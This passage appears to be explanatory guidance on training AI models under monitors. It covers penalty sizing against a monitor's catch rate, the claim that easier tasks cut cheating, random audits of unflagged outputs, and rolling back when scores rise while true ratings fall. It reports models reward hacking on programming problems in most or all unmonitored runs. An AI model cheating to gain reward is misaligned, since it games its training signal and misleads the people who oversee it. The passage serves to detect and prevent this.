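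The size of a penalty should depend on how much the monitor catches. In the programming example, a monitor that catches 90% of cheating with 10% false alarms needs a penalty of at least 2.4 for honesty to earn more reward than cheating, while the probe needs 4.7. Improving the monitor is better than raising the penalty. Excluding flagged answers puts less pressure on a probe, but the model never learns that those answers are bad, and excluding them gave no benefit with judges. Fixing the reward helps more than either. In the biography setting, answers were more correct with equal weights and no monitor than with double weight on detail and the best monitor.

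Easier training tasks can also reduce cheating, because honest work then earns more reward. On programming problems that the model could initially solve 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with all unmonitored runs on problems it could solve 20% of the time.

Even with these measures, the builder still needs true ratings during training. The builder should regularly draw a random sample of the current model's outputs and have people or a reliable checking process rate them. Most of the sample should be outputs that raised no alarm, because missed errors are found there. If 300 such outputs contain no error, the builder can be 95% confident that the error rate among all outputs that raised no alarm is below 1%. The sample should also include a few flagged outputs, to show whether the false alarm rate has changed.

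If the score rises while the ratings fall, the builder should stop training and return to the last version that passed the check. Replacing the scorer prevents further damage but doesn't undo what the model has already learned.
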